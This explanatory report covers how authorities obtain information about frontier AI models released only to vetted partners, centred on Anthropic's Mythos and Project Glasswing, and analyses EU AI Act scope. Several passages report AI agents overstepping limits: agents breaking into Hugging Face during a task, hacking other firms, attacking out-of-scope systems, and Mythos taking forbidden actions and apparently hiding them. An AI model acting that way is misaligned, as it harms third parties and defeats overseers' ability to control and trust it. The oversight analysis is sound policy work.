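# How regulators obtain information about frontier AI models released only to selected partners

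## Partner-only releases and the authorities that need to know about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers have mostly sold such models to anyone who opens an account. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each began giving some of their strongest models first, or only, to a selected group of outside users, most of whom defend computer systems against attack. In such a partner-only release, the developer or a government chooses who may use the model, and the public has no access to it.

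The companies' main reason for limiting these releases to partners is computer security. A model that can quickly find software flaws helps whoever has it, and the companies wanted defenders to have it before attackers did. Governments also have a stake, because the flaws may be in software that hospitals, banks and power grids use in countries where nobody has access to the model. But officials can't buy a subscription to find out what the model can do, so they have to rely on what the developer publishes, what the law requires it to hand over, or an agreement to test the model.

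### Who can examine a model

A developer can make a model available in four main ways, and they differ a good deal in how much outsiders can find out.

In internal deployment, only the company's own staff use the model. Nobody else can examine it unless the company invites them in or a law compels it to. A model in this position can still affect the outside world. In July 2026, as Riley (2026) recounts in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, AI agents running in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while pursuing a task that OpenAI had set them. Some developers now publish an account of internal use once a model is out: OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on it. (A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards.)

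In a partner-only release, the chosen organisations send tasks to the model and receive its answers, while the model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Partners learn a lot about what it can do in their own line of work, but they are customers, and the developer's terms govern what they may use it for. An authority that wants to examine the model must become a partner, reach a separate testing agreement with the developer, or have a legal right to access.

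When a model is released publicly through an interface, anyone with an account can use it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for instance, announces that both models are available in ChatGPT Work and Codex and through the company's API, which lets other software call a model. Academics, journalists and regulators can all run their own tests. However, they cannot examine the model's internal workings, and they test it with its safeguards on, meaning its training to refuse dangerous requests and the separate filters that block them.

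Releasing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) for download gives outsiders the most access. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, study its internals, retrain it or remove its safeguards. An authority can examine such a model without permission, but has little chance of getting it withdrawn because others already have copies. When OpenAI launched its first access programme for cyber defenders, it expected many cyber-capable models to become widely available soon, some with open weights.

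### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plan to make the model generally available. It gave access through a new initiative instead. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: three large cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three device or chip makers (Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA), three networking or security companies (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

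The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Apart from the short customer list, the release looks much like an ordinary commercial launch. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for use beyond that (a token is a word or part of one). Partners could reach the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

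Anthropic gave its reasons in the same announcement. Over the previous few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

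Anthropic argued that similar abilities would soon spread to people who would not use them safely, and that defenders needed a head start. It also conceded that it did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release, and planned to try out new ones on a less dangerous model first.

Outsiders could check only part of this. The maintainers of the three programs had already patched those flaws, so Anthropic could describe them openly. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it had found without revealing the details now. Anthropic also published a system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, put it at 244 pages and noted that the company had never before issued one for a model it was not offering commercially. Anthropic reported continuing discussions with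 US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, but mentioned no such talks with any other government.

The group grew quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, reports the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

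A week after that expansion, Anthropic released a version of the product with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. It limited Mythos 5, a version with some of those safeguards lifted, to organisations that already had the preview, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A US government order took both models offline within days, and Mythos 5 returned two weeks later for a small group that the government had approved.

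### The restricted models of late 2026

OpenAI had a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, but took a different view of who should choose the users. OpenAI describes it as a framework based on identity and trust. A security professional applies, the company vets the applicant, and the model then refuses fewer of that person's requests. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber under this approach a week after the Glasswing announcement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* gives the intended scale as thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Fouad Matin, an OpenAI cyber researcher, told reporters that nobody should be picking winners and losers in cybersecurity. He was probably referring to Glasswing. Even so, OpenAI gave the new model first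 to a limited set of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its newest restricted model, on 5 November 2026. OpenAI puts it in the top cybersecurity risk tier of its safety framework. Riley reports that it went first to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the part of OpenAI's security programme for offensive-style work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). OpenAI said all Daybreak Red customers would get the model over the following weeks. By default, API requests must come from networks OpenAI has approved.

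Google runs its restricted releases through the Fairwind Program, which it opened in September. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the participants as a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Gemini 4 Argon went to selected defenders in the programme at the end of that month. Zorz's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that they got the model without its cyber guardrails and that developers, businesses and consumers were to get it later. Google released a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to trusted defenders in late October, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026) from The Culled Criterion, a partly AI-written news site.

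Anthropic has meanwhile moved towards OpenAI's approach. Since 6 October security teams apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers, and the Glasswing members are moving into the highest. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* are quite detailed:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals as well as organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
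- Red Team Access is for organisations that do authorised attacks, with up to 75 approved users each.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's current restricted model. Life scientists can apply through a separate programme. The price has dropped to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. "Partner-only" now covers everyone from the roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic picked in April to an individual bug hunter with a passport and a paid account. Anthropic still decides who gets access and can withdraw it at its sole discretion.

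According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the public can use. An authority that tested Fable 5.2 would therefore learn a good deal about Mythos 5.2. It would learn less about cybersecurity and biology, the areas it would most want to know about, because Fable's safeguards apply there.

### Documents, access and reasons

An authority asking about a restricted model may want any of three things, and getting one does not mean it gets the others.

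Documents about capabilities and safeguards are the easiest to hand over. They include system cards, test results and descriptions of how the developer filters requests and watches for misuse. Their weakness is that the developer chose the tests and wrote up the results. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber beat its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks. Irregular, an outside security lab that examined both, found them broadly comparable except on long, many-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Both findings may be right, since they come from different tests, but a reader who had only OpenAI's summary would not know that Irregular found a narrower advantage.

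Evaluation access lets an authority run its own tests on the model. This is more than an ordinary partner gets. By default, Anthropic's programme lets approved users work on the security of their own code and infrastructure, which is a different task from measuring how dangerous the model is. Test results also depend on which version of the model the testers receive, and testers can't interpret them without knowing which one they have. When OpenAI checked how often GPT-6 Cyber attacked systems outside the scope it had been given, the rate was 0.07% of graded runs without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in deployment, and zero with them.

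Testing a model cannot show an authority why the developer chose these partners, why it released the model when it did, or what would have to change before more people got access. Anthropic's decisions in June show why an authority might ask. On 2 June the company wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. The work may have been nearly finished on 2 June, or Anthropic may have settled for safeguards less robust than it had described. An authority would need the company's internal assessment from that week to find out which.

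### The authorities

Several kinds of public body want this information, but only some are regulators in the strict sense, with legal power to demand answers from a company and penalise it for refusing.

The AI Office is one authority that needs to know about partner-only releases. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Through it, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. No other European body has such powers over the developers of these models. The Decoder reported in *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* that the office had more than 125 staff in the spring of 2026 and had serious trouble hiring the previous autumn.

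Financial supervisors, such as the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, regulate banks and other financial firms, and they need to know whether a new model puts payment systems at risk. They have no general authority over an AI developer, but they can question a bank that uses its model, and one of the original Glasswing partners was a bank.

ENISA advises EU institutions and member states on cybersecurity and helps them coordinate, but it cannot give orders to developers. National cyber agencies, such as Germany's BSI, warn of threats and help deal with attacks. Some also supervise operators of critical infrastructure, which again gives them power over a model's users but not its developer. These agencies have to ask developers for information, and in April most European agencies had received very little. Developers do have commercial and political reasons to cooperate, and by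 June OpenAI was reporting partnerships with seven governments and with EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no power to compel them. It has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, by The Decoder's count. It had tested Mythos Preview within about a week of the announcement.

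Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models and is not a regulator either. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which effectively banned Mythos 5 in June, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

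## What authorities cannot see when a release is restricted

When a company releases a model to the public, an authority learns a good deal about it without asking the company. Researchers test the model, users complain about it, security teams publish the flaws they find, and journalists and rival companies scrutinize the developer's claims. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a study of how the law treats models that companies use only in-house, points out that this information reaches regulators whatever the company chooses to disclose.

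A partner-only release weakens all of these signals. Fewer people have access to the model, and their contracts limit what they may use it for and sometimes what they may tell others. If the model's main use is finding software flaws, partners also can't responsibly publish most of their results for months. Journalists, rivals and the authority then have little besides the developer's own account. How much information still gets through varies by signal. Mythos Preview is the best-documented case.

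### What still gets through

When a release is restricted, outside groups can still test the model, but only if the developer invites them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. By late May Anthropic could also cite strong results from tests by AISI and the security company XBOW, and from two new academic benchmarks. These were real outside tests, but Anthropic had supported the development of both benchmarks, and only people it had given access could repeat the work. The Next Web reported that researchers lacked the access they needed to verify the company's claims. It cited Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who found it hard to judge how significant Mythos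 was without more hands-on testing.

Limiting what partners can use a model for reduces user reports further. The public uses a model for everything from homework to medical questions, and some people complain when it goes wrong. Anthropic's terms restricted Mythos Preview to cybersecurity, so partners had little occasion to find out how it behaved elsewhere. Anthropic also lost some of its own feedback. It runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards, and gathers intelligence on misuse, but it planned to base both on its publicly available models because of the unusual nature of this release.

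Contracts also affected what partners could disclose. Quartz (2026) reports that partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports Anthropic's account that there was never a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but that partners had asked for confidentiality and their agreements provided it. Some partners worried that attackers would target them. In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code with outsiders, including regulators and government agencies.

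For about five weeks, an authority that asked a partner for information might have got none. It would also have had trouble knowing whom to ask, since Anthropic had named only eleven of the roughly fifty organisations. The new rule lets partners share information but doesn't require them to. It mostly covers software flaws, and it is unclear from Anthropic's description whether a partner could report that the model itself had misbehaved.

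Published flaws are the most concrete evidence of what the model can do, but they come late. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. Anthropic itself calls disclosed flaws a "lagging indicator" of what AI models can do. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical post at launch, that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, which they conceded made some of their claims hard to verify.

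Patches have been slow to arrive. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629 of them. A ledger lists the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, but each entry at first shows only a digital fingerprint and a date. The severity rating appears once Anthropic has sent its report, and the name of the affected program appears only when the disclosure period ends. Until the name appears, a national agency can see that a serious flaw exists but can't tell whether its hospitals run the software.

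Outsiders can count the ledger's entries. About five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck found that only 10.5% of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed had reached the ledger, and that 0.8% were fixed. These figures are useful for judging how well the clean-up is going but of little use for assessing the model, because the dashboard combines Mythos Preview's work with that of other Claude models. It also covers only open-source software, whereas partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own systems by late May.

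Journalists had to work from Anthropic's numbers. Tom's Hardware called the launch a sales pitch and objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. That figure came from Anthropic's technical post, which reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those cases. The objection turned out to be fair. By 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. The two samples differ, so the figures don't contradict each other, but anyone extrapolating from the first would have expected a better result from the second. Outsiders didn't have the data, so the less flattering figure also had to come from Anthropic, six weeks later.

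Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in building AI models, were launch partners for Mythos Preview and could probably have judged it better than most regulators. But Anthropic gave them the model for defensive work on its own terms, and they also sold access to it through their cloud services, which gave them little reason to criticise it in public.

Restricting a release affects the developer's own documents least, provided that the developer decides to write them. The system card for Mythos Preview contains facts that outsiders could hardly have learned and that a company interested only in good publicity would have omitted. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. The company had seen its models take clearly forbidden actions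 on rare occasions and, more rarely still, apparently try to hide them. It had also discovered oversights late in its testing.

The card gives less information about the reasons for restricting the release. Anthropic notes that its decision to hold the model back did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for managing catastrophic risks, so outsiders can't use the policy to work out what would change that decision. Anthropic also published a partly redacted risk report on the model. Its technical staff could read the redacted passages, and it planned to show them to some external reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

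### Eight agencies in April 2026

In the week after the announcement, POLITICO asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. According to The Decoder, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it had opened talks, and it had not been able to test the model. Claudia Plattner, the head of the BSI, said the talks had given her agency meaningful insight into how the model worked. ENISA declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office spoke regularly with Anthropic under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but POLITICO got no answer on whether they discussed Mythos.

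The Dutch agency said the actual impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify without technical details", as quoted in Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party*.

The survey was small and came from the first days of the affair, and an agency that won't confirm talks may still be having them. Gizmodo read POLITICO's report as suggesting that some of the eight had received a limited preview. Still, Britain's AISI had by then tested the model and published its results. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing a successor, Mythos 5, by September.

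The delay hindered defence as well as regulation. As The Next Web argued, agencies that could not see the findings could not check whether their own systems were affected or start repairs. After learning that Mythos had found flaws in financial software widely used in the eurozone, the European Central Bank did what it could and convened the area's banks to discuss the implications.

### How far the gaps for internal models carry over

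Writing in January 2026, before Project Glasswing, Kwon and Casper examined the AI Act and its Code of Practice, new laws in California and New York, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress. They identified three gaps through which an internally deployed model could escape oversight: unclear scope, one-off assessment of systems that keep changing, and information asymmetry, meaning the company knows far more than the regulator. In a partner-only release, outsiders do have the model, which affects each gap to a different degree.

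The main legal effect of releasing a model to partners is to make it clearer whether the law applies. This is often unclear for an internal model, because the company may use the same system for research, which the law tends to exempt, and for everyday work. The California and New York laws mention "extensive" internal use, but neither defines it. Much of this uncertainty goes away once partners have the model, because both states define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and a Glasswing partner is a third party. The matter was less settled in Europe, where officials spent part of April working out whether EU law applied.

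Authorities may miss changes to a restricted model, as they may with an internal one. A company can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools without any change counting as a release. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that passes an assessment in January and is substantially different by March, although the company considered each change too small to report. Customers of a restricted model make this harder, because they build their work around a particular version and want it to stay the same. Anthropic has given its restricted models version numbers (Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 followed the Preview), so an authority can at least ask about a particular version. The system card for Mythos 5.1 compares its cyber abilities with those of Mythos 5.

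But the setup around a model can change while its version stays the same. Partners wrote custom instructions for Mythos Preview, and both they and Anthropic used it with software that maps a program's code and sends out helper agents to scan it. Such additions can make a model much more effective. The release can also change, as it did when the June expansion took Glasswing to roughly 200 organisations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). That is four times as many as in April, so there are more places where someone could steal or misuse access, even if the model is identical.

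A restricted release reduces the information asymmetry between developer and regulator, but much of it remains. A regulator may not know that an internal model exists, because it may give off no outside signals, whereas a restricted model has users the regulator can question and usually an announcement. But that announcement can come late. Many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. Each partner also has only some of the information. A bank knows what the model found in the bank's software, but has no particular reason to know what Anthropic's tests for biological weapons showed or why a hospital network was refused access.

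Kwon and Casper argue that these gaps can create a circular problem for regulators. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then demands information, judges whether the company has complied and enforces the rules. To take the first step with an internal model, the regulator needs to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it. But it can't compel the company to reveal those things until it has taken that step. The bill in Congress would let officials request even a model's code and weights, but only from a developer they already knew to be covered. New York partly addresses the problem by making large developers register, though registration identifies only the companies and not the models they run internally.

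When a developer publicly announces a partner-only release, authorities learn most of the basic facts but still have to work out what to ask for. It was public knowledge in April that Mythos Preview existed, who had made it and roughly how capable its maker thought it was. But an official who has never heard of a test can't request its results, and a broad demand for everything relevant leaves the company to decide what is relevant. Anthropic's system card helps, perhaps unintentionally, by mentioning things an authority could request by name, such as the 24-hour review in February. With a developer that publishes less, the authority may have to wait for something to go wrong. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Euronews, that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms.

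### The arguments over restriction and secrecy

Developers argue for restricting release because access itself is dangerous. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a computer remotely and had a complete, working attack the next morning. In one experiment, Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while the company's previous best model, Opus 4.6, did so twice in several hundred attempts. A thousand runs against OpenBSD, which turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings, cost less than $20,000. A public release in April would have given these capabilities to any criminal who could pay for access, while most of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly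 share Mythos flaws* reports that OpenAI also cites the risk of misuse as its reason for vetting users of Daybreak.

There is a separate reason to keep the findings secret, which is that a good description of an unpatched flaw gives an attacker most of what they need. Patches also come slowly. A serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds takes two weeks to patch on average, and some volunteer maintainers of open-source software have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Each agency that receives a list of unpatched flaws is another place from which someone can steal it.

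Even Kwon and Casper, who favour more oversight, accept that developers have legitimate trade secrets and that information given to a government can escape through transparency laws or security breaches. When Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, a source close to the talks told Agence Europe (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*) that a framework for secure access had to come first. Sharing a model with partners may be no safer. Superintelligence Europe's newsletter *Mythos breached, Merz's ultimatum, OpenAI EMEA, Nicosia* (2026) reported in April that Mythos had leaked through a vendor. If that is right, the leak happened when only about 50 organisations were meant to have the model, which supports both keeping the list short and having someone outside the company check the company's security.

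Other reasons for restriction have less to do with safety. A commentary from CEPA, a think tank, calls the exclusion of Europe a rational choice, partly because releasing Mythos there would have exposed Anthropic to strict scrutiny. Avoiding scrutiny may explain a company's behaviour, but it doesn't protect anyone from hackers. ITPro also mentions a suspicion that the caution was partly marketing. Anthropic could have been motivated by both caution and marketing, and its public statements can't settle how much each mattered.

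The critics who spoke to POLITICO mostly objected to who was making the decisions. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were choosing how to handle such risks, and wanted ways for governments or third parties to review the technology. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who advised the Commission on the Code of Practice, called for agreed rules on disclosure and oversight. Daniel Privitera, who founded the Berlin non-profit KIRA, complained that Europe had no plan for securing access to the most capable models, which he said would become critical in the coming years.

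Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic US congressman, criticised the confidentiality terms in a letter to Anthropic on 18 May. According to Quartz, he argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic had begun relaxing the terms the week before, so his letter can't have prompted that decision, although the change came amid wider pressure.

The two sides disagree less than it may seem. The developers' strongest arguments are against giving the model to everyone and against publishing open flaws, while Bengio and Schaake asked for review and oversight by people outside the company. An authority could test a model under tight security, or read about flaws in confidence, without making either public. Kwon and Casper point to industries that already work this way: US nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies submit detailed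 trial plans before testing on people. The remaining risk is that an authority's own security is poor, which is a serious worry with some agencies and a reason to choose and equip them carefully. The danger of misuse also does little to justify withholding the reasons for a release, since a developer can explain to a regulator why a bank got access before a hospital without revealing any flaws.

Some critics want to go further than access. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, notes that EU law does not usually leave such decisions about medicines, aircraft or chemicals to the manufacturer, and proposes that the most capable AI models should also need authorisation before they reach the market. This would have done little about the six weeks in which Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos Preview. It would also require a regulator able to judge the model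 for itself, and Farrell says the AI Office would have to offer better pay and more secure jobs to attract the experts.

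## Deciding whether the law applies to a model that only partners can use

Before the AI Office can demand anything from a developer, it has to establish that the AI Act covers the developer's model. This is easy for a model on general sale in Europe, but it can be uncertain for a partner-only release because the Act, much like a product safety law, makes a company's duties depend on whether it has put a product on the EU market. All eleven launch partners that Anthropic named for Mythos Preview, for example, are headquartered in the United States.

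An official has to decide whether the model is a general-purpose AI model, whether it carries systemic risk (which brings stricter duties on testing and security), and whether its provider has placed it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. So even if the Act covered Mythos Preview in April, the Commission could not yet fine Anthropic for breaking it.

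### General purpose and systemic risk

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. The model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and be suitable for building into many other products. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10^24 operations, because its task is so narrow.

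A contract that permits only one use, such as Anthropic's terms limiting Mythos Preview to cybersecurity, doesn't make a model narrow enough for that exception, because the definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A model that could only search source code for flaws would have a better claim. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing for AI companies by the law firm Slaughter and May, treats this as a gap in the law because a specialised model with very disruptive abilities could launch in Europe and escape the systemic-risk rules completely.

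A general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once the training compute passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb. A standard estimate for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks such capabilities. If the European Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold, so a provider can't postpone them by contesting the presumption.

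The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. This matters because compute is only a rough guide to ability. Slaughter and May point to distillation, in which a small student model learns from the outputs of a large teacher model. The student can pick up many of the teacher's abilities, but the teacher's training compute doesn't count towards the student's total.

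Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider when it designates a model. They include size, training data, benchmark results and reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Reach is poorly suited to restricted releases, because a model with fifty partners would fall far below that threshold however dangerous it was. The Commission would have to base its decision on the model's capability, and the developer may hold most of the evidence for that.

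Systemic risk is easy to establish for the strongest restricted models. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by another law firm, CMS, finds little realistic doubt that Mythos qualifies, since the Act's recitals specifically mention offensive cyber capabilities. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but don't create duties of their own. CMS adds that the Commission could apparently designate such a model without having evaluated it, though the firm doubts that this would achieve much. Designation classifies a model but doesn't place it on the European market.

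### What counts as the EU market

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a model "for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of a commercial ...".

These definitions require a supply, a commercial setting and a link to the EU market, and most arguments about partner-only releases concern one of those requirements. The definitions set no minimum number of customers, do not require public access, and can be met wherever the developer is based.

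The technical route by which partners reach a model hardly affects whether the law applies. Recital 97 mentions software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies, and the Commission's guidelines also list cloud services and models built into applications. Glasswing partners reached Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or one of three large clouds, which are ordinary commercial routes.

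The Commission goes further and includes some models that never leave the company. Recital 97 exempts a provider's use of its own model for "purely internal processes" only if the processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and the use does not affect people's rights. The Commission therefore lists internal use as a route to market when it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. A lender that trained its own model and used it only internally to reject loan applicants would be covered.

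The exemption for research and testing is an argument against applying the Act to these models. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. But Article 2(8) ends with an important limit: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion."

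### Four invented releases

Suppose a Californian developer trains a model with well over 10^25 operations and gives it to ten American companies, under contracts that forbid its use outside the United States. The developer hasn't supplied the model for use on the EU market, so on a plain reading it has no duties there. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, supports this reading. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that, under the guide, supplying a product counts as making it available on the Union market only if the product is intended for end use there.

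The contracts matter more than the partners' nationality. If the contracts let one partner's engineers in Dublin use the model, the developer is supplying it for use in the Union, and the AI Office would have a good case that the Act applies. To find out, the office would need to see the contracts or the access logs, but it cannot demand them until it has shown that the Act applies. Kwon and Casper described the same circular problem for internal models.

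If a developer gives a German electricity company access to its model through an API and charges by the token, it is supplying the model for use in the EU in the course of business, and so has placed it on the market. The developer's duties are the same as if millions of Europeans had accounts. Calling the arrangement a preview or a pilot wouldn't change them, because the EU AI Act has no exception for small launches.

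An American partner that sells its own product in Europe is harder to classify. If a company's email filter has customers in France and sends each suspicious message to the model for assessment, the model is part of an application on the EU market, which is one of the Commission's listed routes. Under the guidelines, the provider is normally the developer. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, including for products that others build on its model, the partner becomes the provider. The AI Office could then ask an email-security firm for training records that the firm has never seen. Slaughter and May make a similar complaint about the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, under which a user can take on a provider's duties without the knowledge to fulfil them.

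The answer changes if the same partner uses the model only in its own offices, to search the filter's code for flaws. French customers get a safer filter but never use the model. The rule on essential internal processes is little help to the AI Office here, because Recital 97 refers to a provider using its "own model", and the partner is using another company's. If scanning code in California did count as placing a model on the EU market, so would using almost any AI tool, anywhere, to write software that Europeans buy.

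Finally, the developer offers a university laboratory in Delft three months of free access for security research. Supply counts even when it is free, so the lack of a fee doesn't exempt the developer. The developer could argue that lending a model to one laboratory isn't a commercial activity. That argument might work if the loan happened once and the developer had nothing to sell, but it would be much less convincing if the trial was the first step in a sales campaign.

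The developer could also rely on the testing exemption in Article 2(8), which covers activity "regarding" AI systems or models. Whether it applies depends on what the laboratory does with the model. Researchers who attack the model's safeguards so that the developer can repair them before release are testing the model. But if researchers use the model to look for flaws in hospital software, they are studying the software and the model is only a tool, so the exemption fits their work poorly. If the hospital's systems are live, the limit on real-world testing may rule out the exemption anyway.

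### Mythos Preview in April 2026

At launch, Anthropic's Project Glasswing most resembled the case of an American partner scanning its own code. CMS thought it unclear whether the EU had any authority over Mythos at that point.

One issue was the Act's territorial reach. The Act extends to cases where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", and CMS was unsure whether that would cover a model that was blocked in Europe but used to hack software there. Slaughter and May observe that a single AI-generated post, made in the US and shared on social media in the EU, could in principle bring its original provider within scope. But they also quote the Commission's transparency guidelines, in which the Commission takes the view that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" shouldn't be enough by itself.

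However, the clause concerns AI systems, which consist of a model plus the parts that make it usable, such as an interface. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market in the Union. Even if a patch written with Mythos counted as output used in Europe, that would trigger the rules on systems but not the systemic-risk duties, which are the ones the AI Office would want to enforce.

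CMS's other reason was that Anthropic could probably use the exemption for research and testing. It acknowledged the exemption's limit on real-world testing but judged that the limit probably didn't apply to Project Glasswing. This seems generous to Anthropic. The partners were looking for flaws in software already in wide use, and the company had set a price for use beyond the free credits and was selling access through three cloud providers. A developer can learn a lot about its model from such an arrangement, as it can from any group of customers.

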